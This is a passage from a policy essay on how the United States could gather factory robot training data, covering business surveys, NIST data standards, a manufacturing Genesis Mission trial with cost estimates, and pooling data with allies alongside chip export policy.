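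Measurement is the cheapest of the three options and should probably come first. The Census Bureau already asks American businesses every few weeks whether they use AI. It could also ask manufacturers whether they keep the data from their machines, whether anyone retrains a model on that data, and how the error rate changed. Within a year or so, the answers would show whether many factories have a working deployment-and-data loop or only a few large companies do. If few American factories have one, it would be reasonable to doubt that many Chinese ones do. The survey wouldn't measure China directly, and companies may not want to reveal their error rates, but even rough figures would be better evidence than a case from a supplier's speech.

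Common data standards would let developers train a model on data from several factories. They might specify how to record camera images, joint positions, the task and whether it succeeded. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the government, would be the obvious body to organise this. Standards would remove a technical obstacle to sharing data, but they wouldn't give companies a reason to share it. China's experience shows this limit, since companies there still hold back their most valuable data.

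A manufacturing version of the Genesis Mission could give manufacturers a reason to share their data. The original mission is easier because the government owns much of the scientific data its laboratories produce, whereas it doesn't own data from factories. The manufacturing program could offer companies free robots, computing time or early use of the resulting models in exchange for recordings. It could also choose sites with different products and layouts, since variety helps robots more than repetition.

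A trial would cost little. AgiBot's largest training run on its fleet took about 660 robot-hours for five tasks. If a hundred American sites each supplied that much, the total would be 66,000 hours. At $200 an hour, including staff, the trial would cost about $13 million, roughly the price of 300 B300 chips. Persuading a hundred companies to admit cameras and outside engineers would be much harder than paying for the trial.

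Critics could object that governments are bad at choosing commercial technology, and that a public programme might collect large numbers of recordings nobody uses, as some Chinese organisations seem to have done. An American programme could reduce this risk by letting manufacturers propose the tasks and by stopping payment when a model trained on the data does no better than one trained without them. It could also control access to the recordings so that competitors don't get another free dataset. The president's order already lists advanced manufacturing among the Genesis Mission's fields, so a trial would need money from Congress more than new powers.

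The United States could also combine a modest amount of varied real data with a lot of simulation, rather than copy China's approach. This would make use of American companies' advantage in chips. Tighter chip controls would make it harder for Chinese developers to do the same, so chip policy and data policy would support each other here.

#### Pooling with allies

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States can't match China's scale alone, and that only a coalition pooling its demand and production could. Industrial robot installations support this argument. The United States installs few robots compared with China, but all countries outside China together installed about 250,000 in 2024, not far below China's total.

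No coalition would include every other country, and German or Japanese manufacturers may be as reluctant to share data with American companies as Chinese manufacturers are to share it with each other. European privacy law would complicate recordings that show workers. But Japan, Germany and South Korea have large robot industries that sell to factories worldwide. If these countries and the United States agreed on one data format, developers would have access to more kinds of factory than any purely American programme could give them.

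The MATCH Act and an allied data pool both depend on the Netherlands, Japan and a few other countries. Washington is threatening those countries' chip equipment makers, which makes an agreement to pool data harder to reach. The US government may have to decide how much pressure it can apply for the MATCH Act without losing the data pool.
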